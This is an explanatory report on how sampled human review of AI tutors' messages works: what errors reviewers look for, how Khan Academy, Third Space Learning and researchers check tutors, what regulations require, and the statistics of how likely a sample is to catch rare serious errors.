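# Human review of sampled AI tutor outputs: how much is checked, what is missed, and how well reviewers do

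## What is sampled human review of an AI tutor?

In sampled human review, experts check an AI tutor by reading a chosen share of what it writes to students. They look for serious errors, meaning outputs that could harm a student or teach something false. The main reason for sampling is cost, since a single tutor can talk with thousands of students at once and a teacher reads one conversation at a time.

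An AI tutor uses a language model (a program that generates text in response to text) to talk with students and help them learn. The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards for England updated in January 2026, counts personal tutors among the "conversational agents" that answer questions and guide learners through tasks. Students can also use general-purpose chatbots for homework. NSSA's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a brief from a Stanford University group that studies tutoring, separates such chatbots from tools that developers build around learning goals and from tools that assist a teacher behind the scenes. It also distinguishes AI-only tutoring from tutoring in which a person oversees the exchange and steps in when needed.

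Developers test AI tutors before release, but there are also reasons to read real conversations afterwards. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give two in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Tests run in controlled settings that leave out much of what real users do, and a model can produce different outputs from the same input. A tutor that explained a topic correctly in every test may still get it wrong for a student.

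### From a student's question to the log

*Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser, 2026) describes one system in enough detail to trace a message through it. The tutor helps first-year business students learn Python, a programming language.

A student working at home types a question into a web page that also shows the task and the student's own code. The page sends the question to a server program called the prompt manager, along with the task description and the unfinished code if the student's settings allow it. Each request carries a thread identifier that links it to earlier messages in the same exchange. The prompt manager passes the material to a language model run by OpenAI, which follows standing instructions. A search step finds relevant passages in the lecture slides and assignments, the model generates a reply based on them, and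 the prompt manager returns the reply to the student's screen. A follow-up question goes through the same steps under the same identifier. The system logs each interaction with the time and the task.

In this report, a message is one reply by the tutor, and a conversation is the whole exchange with one student on one occasion. Some developers call a conversation a session or a thread.

A reviewer has to judge a tutor's messages from the log alone. If the tutor told a student that her loop was fine, the reviewer can't tell whether that was true without the code that was on her screen at the time. The Department for Education expects products to record both prompts and responses. Reviewers need at least these, but they may not be enough for a programming or geometry tutor.

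### Serious errors

Researchers classify tutors' mistakes in many ways, but five kinds cover most of what a reviewer looks for. The example of each kind is invented.

The clearest kind of error is a false statement. A student asks for the median of 3, 9, 4, 8 and 5, and the tutor replies that it is 4, the number in the middle. The numbers have to be put in order first, which makes the median 5. A tutor can also invent details of the student's work, such as by congratulating her on a third step she never wrote. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) includes instructions for an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. The instructions have separate categories for invented details of the student's solution, invented details of the task, and incorrect feedback.

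A tutor can also mark a correct answer wrong. Suppose a student solves 2(x + 3) = 14, correctly types x = 4, and gets the reply "Close! Check how you expanded the bracket." The message is polite and plausible, and a reviewer who does not work through the equation will probably pass it. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), a study of children using an AI tutor with Scratch, a programming language for beginners, has a code for messages that point to the wrong place, and its example involves a block that was already correct. Human tutors make this mistake too. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes one who told a computer science student that a correct answer was wrong, then noticed and took it back. In the same study, an AI tutor made the opposite mistake and accepted a description that had a program's effect backwards, which belongs with the false statements.

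A tutor's message may give away a solution without containing any mistake. For example, a student asks whether a program that adds the numbers from 1 to 10 needs a variable for the total, and the tutor posts the finished program. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main danger of AI tutors is this kind of answer rather than toxic content, because a fluent, complete answer removes the effort through which students learn. One such message does little damage, though, so a service could reasonably count only repeated cases as serious. The same program might also be acceptable later in the conversation, because the Department for Education expects products to show a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt.

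Harmful content includes pornography, bullying, and anything that encourages self-harm, suicide or eating disorders. For example, a fourteen-year-old working on a nutrition worksheet might mention wanting to lose weight before the summer, and the tutor might suggest skipping dinner.

The remaining kind of error is an omission, where the tutor misses a sign that a child is in danger. For example, a student working on fractions writes, "I have to finish before he gets home or he'll hit me again." The tutor tells the student to be quick and asks for a common denominator of 3 and 4. It explains the fractions correctly but alerts nobody. The Department for Education expects products to detect signs of distress, direct the learner to human help and notify the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. Real signs are often less obvious than this one. MagicSchool's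 *Student Moderations*, a guide to software that screens students' messages, distinguishes a student who expresses thoughts of self-harm from one who is discussing self-harm in a novel. A human reviewer has to make the same judgement, sometimes from a single line.

Where a service draws these boundaries affects every number it later reports. If it counts giving away a solution as a serious error, its error rate may be many times higher than that of a competitor with the same tutor and a narrower definition.

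### The choices that define a review scheme

A person can read an AI tutor's message before or after the student sees it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes review before sending in British secondary schools. When a student chose a wrong answer on Eedi's mathematics platform, the platform prompted LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching, to draft a reply. The prompt contained the question, the student's answer, the misconception behind that answer, and an instruction not to give the solution. A human tutor approved the draft, edited it or wrote a new one before the platform sent the reply. The log kept the draft, the tutor's decision and the final message, so a later reader could see both the model's mistakes and what the student received.

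In review after sending, a person reads logged messages that the student may have received an hour or a month earlier. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, likewise separates two kinds of oversight for automated decisions in general. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person can intervene before an output takes effect, from audits after the decision. Review before or after sending can cover every message or only some.

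A review scheme also needs a rule for choosing which outputs the reviewer reads. In random sampling, outputs are chosen by chance, regardless of their content. In flagged review, people read the outputs that software or users have marked as suspect. Khan Academy partly uses flagged review. Its help page *Why did Khanmigo flag my conversation?* explains that software flags conversations with its tutor, that human review supplements the software, and that some flagged conversations turn out to be appropriate.

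Flags direct reviewers to outputs that are probably wrong, but a person or program has to notice the problem first. A student who now believes that the median is the middle number in a list, sorted or not, has no reason to complain. Content platforms have the same problem, and the measurement system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) is meant to capture what users experienced, "not only what was reported".

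Reviewers can read single messages or whole conversations. Single messages are quick to read and easy to count, but several of the errors above are hard to judge from them. The "Close!" message looks fine until the reviewer sees the answer it refers to, and five modest hints can add up to a complete solution. Hazra and colleagues define a tutor's safety over the full interaction for similar reasons. In *LLteacher* (2025), a tool for statistics homework, the teacher grades the assignment by reading the student's entire conversation with the model. Whole conversations take longer to read, so a reviewer covers fewer students in an hour. The reviewer also learns less about the tutor's work across a school from fifty messages in two long conversations than from fifty messages to fifty students.

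Reviewers vary by system. The supervisors in the Eedi trial were qualified teachers. Khan Academy's *What safety features does Khanmigo have?* describes chat histories that are open to parents and, where applicable, to teachers and school administrators. MagicSchool recommends that a counselor or administrator attend to urgent alerts and leaves lesser flags to the teacher. A reviewer's expertise affects what they catch. A mathematics teacher will spot a wrong median but may be unsure how to interpret an ambiguous remark about home, while a counselor may have the opposite difficulty. Reviewers also disagree with one another. Meta, the owner of Facebook, sometimes has two people label the same item and brings in a third to break a tie. Software can do some of the reviewing. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) proposes an automated check of feedback, backed by periodic human audits and rules for escalating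 feedback that fails the check.

### Stopping errors, finding faults and estimating how often they occur

Review can do three different jobs, and a scheme that suits one of them may be useless for another.

Human review can stop an error before it reaches a student only if a person reads the AI tutor's draft before it is sent, as Eedi's tutors did. This protects only the messages that the person reads, and the student has to wait during the review.

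Human review can find a fault so that developers can fix it for later students, and one example may be enough. A reviewer who finds the wrong median can ask whether the course material, the instructions or the model caused it, and the developers can correct it and add the case to their tests. Rao and colleagues describe this feedback into design and testing as one of the benefits of monitoring. Flagged messages work well for this purpose because it hardly matters how the reviewer found the fault.

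Sampled review can also estimate how often errors occur, but reviewers then need a random sample and must count the good messages as carefully as the bad ones. Facebook (2019) compared its version of this job to measuring air pollution: people label a sample of the content that users saw, and the company calculates what share should not have been there. Such an estimate does not correct a student's misunderstanding of, for example, the median.

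Review after sending can find faults and estimate how often they occur, but it cannot stop an error, because the student has already read the message by the time the reviewer opens it. The service can still send a correction, or a teacher can telephone a parent, but how much good that does depends on the delay. A wrong median corrected within the week has probably done little harm. For a child who is afraid of being hit, a reviewer who works through last week's sample on Monday may be several days too late. Even a supervisor who watches a live conversation and steps in after a bad message can prevent only later errors.

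### Four rates

Four quantities describe how such a scheme performs. The review rate (f) is the share of all outputs that a human reads. The error rate (p) is the share of all outputs that contain a serious error. Reviewer sensitivity (s) is the share of serious errors in the reviewed outputs that the reviewer notices. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that a reviewer marks as errors.

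In a hypothetical week, a tutor sends 1,000 messages, and 40 of them contain a serious error (p = 4%). Reviewers read a random quarter of the messages (f = 25%). They notice 80% of the serious errors in the messages they read (s = 80%) and wrongly mark 5% of the sound ones. Random samples vary, but suppose this one contains exactly a quarter of the errors.

| | Serious error | Sound | All |
|---|---|---|---|
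| Read and marked as an error | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Read and passed | 2 | 228 | 230 |
| Not read | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| All messages | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The reviewers caught 8 of the 40 errors. Of the other 32, 30 were in messages nobody reviewed, and reviewers missed 2. The share caught is the review rate times the sensitivity, 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. Perfect reviewers would have raised it only to 25%. If the reviewers read the messages after they were sent, all 40 errors reached students, including the 8 that were caught.

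False alarms also distort the estimate. Reviewers marked 20 of the 250 messages they read, which suggests an error rate of 8%, twice the true rate of 4%. A careful second look at the marked messages would clear the 12 sound ones and leave 8 errors in 250, or 3.2%. That is slightly too low because it omits the 2 errors the reviewers failed to mark.

A real service never has all the figures in this table. It knows that its reviewers read 250 messages and marked 20, and it can check those 20 again. It doesn't know how many errors the reviewers overlooked, how many were in messages they didn't read, or what the reviewers' sensitivity is. One way to measure sensitivity is to use planted errors, which are known mistakes put among the outputs to see whether reviewers notice them.

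## How are AI tutors' outputs checked in practice?

Khan Academy and Third Space Learning both run AI tutors for schoolchildren, and both say publicly that software screens every conversation and staff read the ones it flags. Neither publishes a review rate for unflagged conversations. Students get the tutor's replies straight away, unlike in the Eedi trials, where a human tutor approved each message first.

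### Khanmigo

Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, described how it checks its tutor, Khanmigo, in AI for Education's *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education*, a webinar held in the months before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. A moderation program scores every exchange for hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. Khan Academy sets a threshold for each score, and any score above it raises a flag. The thresholds have to allow schoolwork, such as an essay on the weapons of the Second World War. If the student is under 18, a parent or teacher gets an email about the flag and decides whether the conversation is a problem. Khan Academy's support staff also review all the flags every morning.

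The staff then read a random sample of unflagged conversations to see what the software missed. Only this step, or a parent or teacher who happens to open the chat log, could catch a kind of danger the software doesn't recognise. The staff can't see images that students shared, such as photographed worksheets, because Khan Academy doesn't store them. DiCerbo did not say how large the sample was. Khan Academy's *Built in the Open* describes how it has since redesigned its platform with the help of pilot school districts, so the routine may have changed.

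Moderation of this kind would not catch the tutor that gave the wrong median, because a polite false statement contains nothing hateful or violent. For mathematics, Khan Academy uses an LLM judge that marks a message as inaccurate if the tutor states something mathematically wrong, rejects a student's valid work or accepts invalid work. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) compares the judge with human labels. The judge missed 41% of the messages that people had labelled as wrong and marked 5% of the sound ones as inaccurate. The researchers, who work at Khan Academy, call this acceptable and plan to improve the judge with more labelled examples.

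Those rates make the judge's raw count misleading. In the earlier example, 40 of the 1,000 messages contain a serious error. If all 40 errors were in the maths, the judge would catch about 24 of them and wrongly mark 48 of the 960 sound messages. It would mark about 72 messages in total (7.2%), and two-thirds of those would be false alarms.

Udeshi and colleagues therefore correct their figures using the judge's known rates of misses and false alarms. The simplest such correction subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of messages marked, then divides by the difference between the judge's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. Here that gives (7.2% − 5%) ÷ (59% − 5%), or about 4%, which is the true error rate. The result depends heavily on the accuracy of the two rates. If the false-alarm rate had risen to 6% unnoticed, the same calculation would give nearly 6%. People therefore have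 to keep labelling new messages by hand to keep the rates up to date. Even a good correction fixes only the total and can't identify the 16 errors the judge missed.

Khan Academy used automated measures like this one in about 20 product tests between October 2025 and April 2026, covering more than 15 million conversations. Each test compared the existing tutor with a changed version and monitored the maths error rate. In one test, a faster model took over checking calculations. After 12 days and 1.35 million conversations, Khan Academy reported that maths accuracy had held steady, but didn't give the error rate. A comparison like this can work with a mediocre judge, as long as the judge makes the same mistakes on both versions. Khan Academy does not say whether the judge scored every conversation or only some.

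To check even 1% of those conversations, people would have to read 150,000 of them, or a little over 800 a day. At three minutes each, which is a guess and probably too quick for anyone who works through the maths, that would take 7,500 hours. A full-time employee works roughly 900 hours in six months, so Khan Academy would need about eight people who did nothing else, or about 28 if each conversation took ten minutes. DiCerbo's reason for automating was that Khanmigo has hundreds of thousands of interactions a day and people can't monitor them all.

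Khan Academy's experts read some real messages when they build test sets. To collect cases in which the tutor gave away the final answer, Udeshi and colleagues ran a second LLM judge over a random sample of real replies. A human expert then read the replies the judge had marked and kept those that did give the answer away. Developers use the resulting 63 examples to check whether a new version of the tutor repeats the mistake. This saves the expert time, but the second judge misses 29% of giveaways, and any kind of giveaway it can't recognise will never reach the expert or the test set.

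### Skye

Third Space Learning's tutor, Skye, teaches maths by talking aloud with the student. The company says it records and transcribes every session, and that a school can ask for any recording. Software looks for possible safeguarding concerns and sorts them into five categories. Category 1, the most severe, is for disclosures, such as a child describing abuse. These trigger an immediate alert, and staff review them in near real time. The other four categories, which include disruptive behaviour, distress and frustration, go into daily reports. A safeguarding team in the UK reviews every flagged session and passes Category 1 concerns to the school's safeguarding lead.

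This arrangement is much better than a weekly sample for the student who wrote that someone would hit him again, if the software recognises the remark. It is less clear how fast a person would respond, because the company promises to escalate Category 1 concerns immediately but elsewhere in the same account says "within hours".

Third Space Learning's five categories of concern are about how the student behaves or feels, so a session in which Skye teaches a wrong method doesn't obviously belong in any of them. The company relies mostly on prevention to avoid that kind of error. Current and former teachers write the lessons, and students see only the slides those teachers made. This should prevent many mistakes, but it can't prevent all of them, because a tutor can show a correct slide and still respond wrongly to what a student says about it. The company also says it would immediately flag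 any unusual behaviour by Skye, but it doesn't explain how the software would recognise such behaviour.

Third Space Learning has a record of every session, so its staff could in principle check any of them. The company does not say how many unflagged sessions they open.

### What researchers have read

In 2024, teaching staff at Harvard reviewed an AI tutor's answers more directly. The tutor, the CS50 Duck, is part of the university's introductory computer science course, CS50, and about 211,000 people had used it by that November. *Improving AI in CS50*, by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, describes how 29 of the course's teaching fellows compared pairs of answers to 50 real student questions. In each pair, the tutor wrote one answer using its current instructions and the other using revised instructions that told it to ask leading questions instead of diagnosing the student's error.

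The fellows made 1,309 comparisons, about 26 for each question, and often disagreed. On debugging questions, 53% of the choices favoured the current version and 46% the revised one. This method was a reasonable way to choose between two sets of instructions, and the developers learned from it that neither was good enough. The comparisons could not have produced an error rate, because the developers had picked the questions by type to emphasise areas they wanted to improve, and the fellows only chose the better of two answers, which could still be bad.

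Liu and colleagues found manual review too slow for a large course, so they used software to search about 10 million messages for blocks of program code, which mattered because the tutor had been instructed not to write students' solutions for them. The software found code in 22% of the tutor's replies and in 48% of conversations. The share of replies with code rose from 20% to 25% when the course moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 to its successor, GPT-4o. A sample of fifty questions would have been far too small to measure that change. However, the software searched only for formatting marks, so it couldn't distinguish a complete solution from a one-line illustration.

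Somebody has to read a tutor's reply to tell whether it gives a solution or a hint. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) describes such a review of an AI tutor in a cybersecurity course at a US public university. Over one semester in 2025, 309 students sent the tutor 142,526 messages in 25,261 conversations. The tutor's instructions were to guide students with questions and avoid giving answers directly. The researchers took a stratified random sample of 379 conversations, dividing the conversations into groups and drawing at random from each, and classified the tutor's last reply in each sampled conversation.

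Two coders worked separately on batches of 50 until they agreed closely, which took three rounds. One of them then coded the rest alone. In 55 of the 379 conversations (14.5%), the last reply gave the solution. The most common kind of last reply told the student what to do next without solving the problem, and made up 46% of the total. The researchers also noticed that similar questions sometimes got a solution in one conversation and guidance in another.

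The number 379 comes from a standard calculation. Tompkins and colleagues wanted a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. That means that if they drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would give a share within 5 points of the true one. For a very large collection of conversations, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384.

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and the 0.05 is the margin. The two 0.5s assume that half of the conversations contain the thing being counted, which is the hardest case to estimate and so the cautious choice when nobody knows the share in advance. A second step allows for the fact that the course had only 25,261 conversations:

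384 ÷ (1 + 383 ÷ 25,261) ≈ 378.3,

which rounds up to 379. In this study that was 1.5% of the conversations. The percentage plays no part in the calculation, though, and the total hardly affects the result. For Khan Academy's 15 million conversations, the same formula gives 385.

So a few hundred conversations can be enough to estimate how often a common fault occurs, even in a huge service. With a result of 14.5%, the margin is a little narrower than planned, and the true share probably lies between 11% and 18%. The same sample would be of little use for a fault that occurs in one conversation in a thousand, because it would most likely contain no examples.

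That range also assumes that the sample represents the whole course, which is doubtful. Tompkins and colleagues drew their conversations from the busiest parts of the course and concentrated on straightforward exercises, where a leaked solution is easiest to recognise. They consider the sample a reliable guide to all the conversations, but the tutor may have behaved differently on harder exercises. They also think 14.5% is slightly too high, because students who receive a solution tend to stop there, while those who get a hint carry on. But the method could also miss leaked solutions, because if a student asked a follow-up question after the tutor gave one away, the coders classified only the reply to the follow-up.

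The coders did not check whether the tutor's replies were correct. In an end-of-course survey, 20 students named wrong or misleading information as a reason they stopped using the tutor or used it less. The study does not show how many of the tutor's replies were wrong.

### What the rules require

The Department for Education's standards for England set no review rate, but they cover alerts in detail. Besides reporting signs of distress, a product should alert a supervisor at the school when a student searches for or reaches harmful content. The school has to enter contact details for its safeguarding lead before it can activate the product, and the most serious alerts should reach that person within an agreed time. Teachers should also receive regular figures on how long each student uses the product and how often students ask it to do their thinking for them.

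The Department for Education notes that the January 2026 update added standards on cognitive development. Under these standards, outside specialists in child safety and educational development should monitor how AI tools affect learners over time, and developers should publish records of expert oversight. A company could probably meet the monitoring standard with surveys and test results, without an expert reading any conversations. The standards do not call for anyone to read a sample of ordinary conversations and check whether the teaching was correct.

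The Department for Education also expects products to keep only the personal data needed for monitoring and safeguarding, and to restrict access to authorised staff. These are sensible protections for children, but they limit who can read a sample and how long conversations remain available. A company that wants outside mathematics teachers to review its tutor would have to plan for these limits from the start.

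The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Systems meant to evaluate learning outcomes are in this class, including when the results steer a student's learning. A tutor that scores a student's answers and uses the scores to choose the next lesson is therefore probably high-risk, while one that only answers homework questions probably is not.

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. A school that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not set what share of a tutor's messages those people should read. These duties were originally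 due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, so schools and developers need to check which date is in force.

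## How likely is a small sample to catch a rare serious error?

The rules for AI tutors don't set a review rate, but a service can estimate what a given rate would catch. A small sample can easily miss rare errors. If ten of a tutor's 100,000 weekly messages contain a serious error and reviewers read a random 1% of the messages, there is about a 90% chance that they see none of the ten.

### The chance of catching at least one error

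With random sampling, the chance that reviewers catch a particular serious error, such as the reply that asked a frightened child for a common denominator, is f × s, where f is the review rate and s is the reviewer sensitivity. If reviewers read 1% of replies and notice half of the serious errors they read, the chance is 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200.

The chance of missing that error is 1 − f s. Suppose the week's messages contain K serious errors, and catching one of them makes it no more or less likely that reviewers catch another. The chance of missing all K is then (1 − f s) multiplied by itself K times. In every other case the reviewers catch at least one, so

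chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f s)^K.

K is the number of messages multiplied by the error rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to get an expected number of failures from a model's measured failure rate, and describes the result as a first approximation. For 100,000 messages and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, K is 10. With a 1% review rate and perfect reviewers, the formula gives a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of catching at least one error. If reviewers notice half of the errors, the chance is 4.9% (1 − 0.995^10). The real number of errors would vary from week to week, but if it varies at random around an average of 10, the first figure only falls from 9.6% to 9.5%.

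| Review rate | Messages read in the week | Chance of at least one catch, perfect reviewers | Chance of at least one catch, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 40.1% | 22.4% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 65.1% | 40.1% |
| 26% | 26,000 | 95.1% | 75.2% |
| 52% | 52,000 | 99.9% | 95.1% |

A service that wants a 95% chance of catching at least one serious error each week therefore has to read about a quarter of its messages if its reviewers notice every error, and about half if they notice only half of the errors. The required reading doubles because the chance depends only on the product of the review rate and the reviewers' sensitivity, which is the share of errors they notice in the messages they read.

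The 95% is the chance of catching at least one error, not the share of errors caught. If reviewers read 26% of the messages and spot every error in them, they catch on average 2.6 of the week's ten errors and miss about seven.

The formula leaves out false alarms, assuming that someone checks every message a reviewer marks. That second check could be most of the work. Reviewers who read 1,000 messages a week and wrongly mark 5% of the sound ones, as in the earlier example, produce about 50 false alarms a week. Even if they never miss an error, they catch one only about every ten weeks, so there are about 500 false alarms for each real error.

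Veterinary researchers use the same formula to judge inspections. *Comparison of Alternative Meat Inspection Regimes for Pigs From Non-Controlled Housing* (Hansen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2018) models how soon Danish meat inspectors would notice bovine tuberculosis on a farm that has 1,200 pigs and sends 200 to slaughter every four weeks. If 12 of the pigs (1%) are infected, inspectors who feel and cut into lymph nodes have a 21% chance of finding at least one case in the first four weeks, compared with 8% for inspectors who only look at the carcass.

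After 24 weeks the inspectors have examined every pig, a review rate of 100%, yet the chance of detection is still only 76% with traditional inspection and 39% with visual inspection. Under the formula, those figures imply that traditional inspection detects about 11% of infected pigs and visual inspection about 4%. Sensitivity is so low because the infection must have caused visible damage, the inspector must see it, it must lie outside the digestive tract for the authorities to treat it as suspicious, and a laboratory test must confirm it. A realistic value of s for an AI tutor should likewise allow for errors that a reviewer can't recognise from the log, such as a wrong comment on code that the log doesn't contain.

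### Where the formula can go wrong

Reviewers don't normally read the same message twice, so each message they read slightly changes the odds for the rest. The formula ignores this, but the effect is small. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* gives the exact formula and considers a shipment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected. If inspectors swabbed 30 of the animals with a perfect test, the chance of finding at least one infected animal would be 66.1% by the exact formula and 65.7% by the simpler one. With thousands of messages and a small sample, the difference is negligible.

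Other assumptions matter more. In a review of methods for showing that a herd or country is free of a disease, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) list three assumptions behind simple calculations about animal disease: a perfect test, an equal chance of infection for every animal, and an equal chance of testing for every animal. They say these usually don't hold. The formula above allows for an imperfect test through s. It also works when errors are more likely in some messages than others, but only if the sample is random. If reviewers choose messages from the morning because that is when they work, f is zero for a student who writes at midnight.

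The formula also assumes that a reviewer who misses one error may still notice the next. This fails when the errors are alike. Suppose all ten errors in a week come from the same wrong rule about dividing fractions, and there is a 50% chance that the reviewers know the rule well enough to spot the mistake. At a review rate of 52%, they almost certainly read at least one of the ten. But they recognise either all the errors they read or none of them, so their chance of catching one is about 50%, not the 95% in the table. Adding a reviewer with different knowledge would raise this chance, while reading more outputs would hardly change it.

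### How many serious errors occur before reviewers catch one

A weekly chance doesn't show directly how many students a serious error reaches before anyone finds out. That number follows from the same product, f s. Let m be the average number of serious errors up to and including the first one that reviewers catch. At least one error has to happen. With probability f s, the reviewers catch it and the count stops at one. Otherwise they are back where they started, with m more errors to come on average. So

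m = 1 + (1 − f s) × m,

which gives m = 1 ÷ (f s).

If reviewers check a random 1% of outputs and notice every error in them, they catch, on average, one in every 100 serious errors. If they notice only half of the errors they see, they catch one in 200. Raising the review rate to 10% improves these rates to one in 10 and one in 20.

This result does not depend on the error rate. A tutor that makes ten serious errors a week and a tutor that makes one will both make an average of 100 before a 1% sample catches any, which takes about ten weeks for the first tutor and nearly two years for the second. The second tutor is still much better for students because it harms fewer of them each week. But a service can't expect its small sample to protect students better because errors have become rare.

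The error rate does determine how much reviewers have to read for each catch. On average they read 1 ÷ (p s) messages, which in the worked case is 10,000 for perfect reviewers and 20,000 for reviewers who notice half the errors. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each one harmfully. It would produce one harmful answer a day on average, although about 37% of days would have none. Perfect reviewers who read 1% of the answers would take about 100 days on average to catch the first, and would have read about a million answers by then.

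Results also vary widely around these averages by chance. At a 1% review rate, reviewers who spot every error they see have an even chance of catching at least one of the first 69 errors, and a 5% chance of catching none of the first 298.

How much a catch helps depends on what caused the error. If one badly worded instruction produces all ten errors a week, the developers can fix it after the first catch and prevent the rest. If ten separate faults each produce one error a week, the first catch still comes after about ten weeks, but fixing that fault leaves the other nine in place. For any particular one of these faults, a 1% sample takes an average of 100 errors, or almost two years, to catch an example. A small random sample is therefore a reasonable way to find faults that repeat often, but it is very slow at finding the others.

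### What a sample with no errors shows

In the worked case, perfect reviewers with a 1% sample find nothing in about nine weeks out of ten, although the tutor made serious errors in every one of those weeks. The service therefore can't report that its tutor made no serious errors just because a sample was clean. A clean sample is still evidence that such errors were not very frequent, because a tutor that made many would probably have had at least one in the sample.

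If a share p of all messages contain a serious error, the chance that one randomly chosen message is sound is 1 − p. The chance that n independent messages are all sound is (1 − p)^n. The higher the error rate, the smaller this chance becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out error rates so high that a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the 95% upper limit, and it solves

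(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

There is a shortcut. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, the limit falls where np is about 3, which makes it

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well for samples of more than about 30. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) credits the exact form to Clopper and Pearson (1934) and the shortcut to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

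If reviewers found no serious errors in a random sample of 379 messages, the number of replies that Tompkins and colleagues classified, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.79% by either formula. For a tutor that sends 100,000 messages a week, that rate would mean 790 serious errors. With 3,617 clean messages, the number of drafts that tutors checked in the Eedi trial, the limit would be 0.083%, or 83 errors a week. The tutor in the worked case makes only ten. Reviewers would find none of them in the smaller sample 96% of the time and none in the larger sample 70% of the time, but they would also find none for many tutors that are several times worse. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 messages and find no serious errors.

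Reviewers need to read far less to catch common faults. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors regularly check that people at AI companies still understand the research their AI systems produce. If 25% of the work would fail such an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Seventeen messages from the worked case would have less than a 0.2% chance of including a serious error.

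A clean sample of 379 is compatible with an error rate of 0.79%, the upper limit, but also with a rate of zero, and nothing in the sample favours the higher figure. The upper limit is therefore not an estimate of the error rate. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a sample of this size would be clean less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

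Published upper limits also differ depending on whether the 5% risk of error is split between a lower and an upper limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the exact method with this split. For a clean sample, splitting the risk raises the upper limit from 3 ÷ n to about 3.7 ÷ n, or from 0.79% to 0.97% for 379 messages. Because the lower limit for a clean sample is zero, many researchers report only the upper one and use the smaller figure.

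A clean sample is even weaker evidence about any one group of students. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that in drug trials the rule of three also works for subgroups, with n as the number of people in the subgroup. If only 40 of the 379 messages went to children under eleven, the limit for those children is about 7%. A company could truthfully report a limit of 0.79% for all its students while knowing very little about the error rate for its youngest.

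### When the sample contains an error

In the worked case, the true rate of serious errors is 0.01%. Finding one in a weekly sample of 1,000 messages would give an estimate of 0.1%, ten times the true rate, and finding more would give a higher estimate. Most weekly samples would contain no serious errors and give an estimate of zero.

An error rate estimated from a small sample is better reported as a range than as a single figure. If reviewers find one error in 1,000 messages, the exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 180. The service should look into the error, but it has learned little about how often such errors happen.

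Even a very large sample leaves considerable uncertainty about rare errors. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a direct count of eight failures in 100,000 outputs from one version of a model. That is a rate of 0.008%, close to the rate in the worked case. The exact 95% interval runs from about 3.5 to 15.8 failures per 100,000, so the true rate could be half or twice the measured one. Software can count failures in 100,000 outputs if the failure is easy to recognise, but people would need months to read that many messages from a tutor.

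### Correcting for reviewers who miss errors

All these limits assume that reviewers notice every serious error they read. If they notice only a share s, a message produces a catch with probability p × s instead of p. The upper limit therefore applies to p × s, and dividing it by s gives the limit for the error rate itself:

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n s).

If reviewers notice half of the errors, the limit doubles to about 1.6% for 379 messages and about 0.17% for 3,617 messages.

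In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) planned how many transcripts to read when looking for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as tasks where the agent could find the answer in a file. To be 95% confident that a flaw affects fewer than 5% of a test's transcripts, a reader who never misses a flaw must read 59 transcripts without finding it. A reader who notices half of the flaws must read 119. Mohl and colleagues assumed that people notice 80% of flaws, which requires about 75 transcripts.

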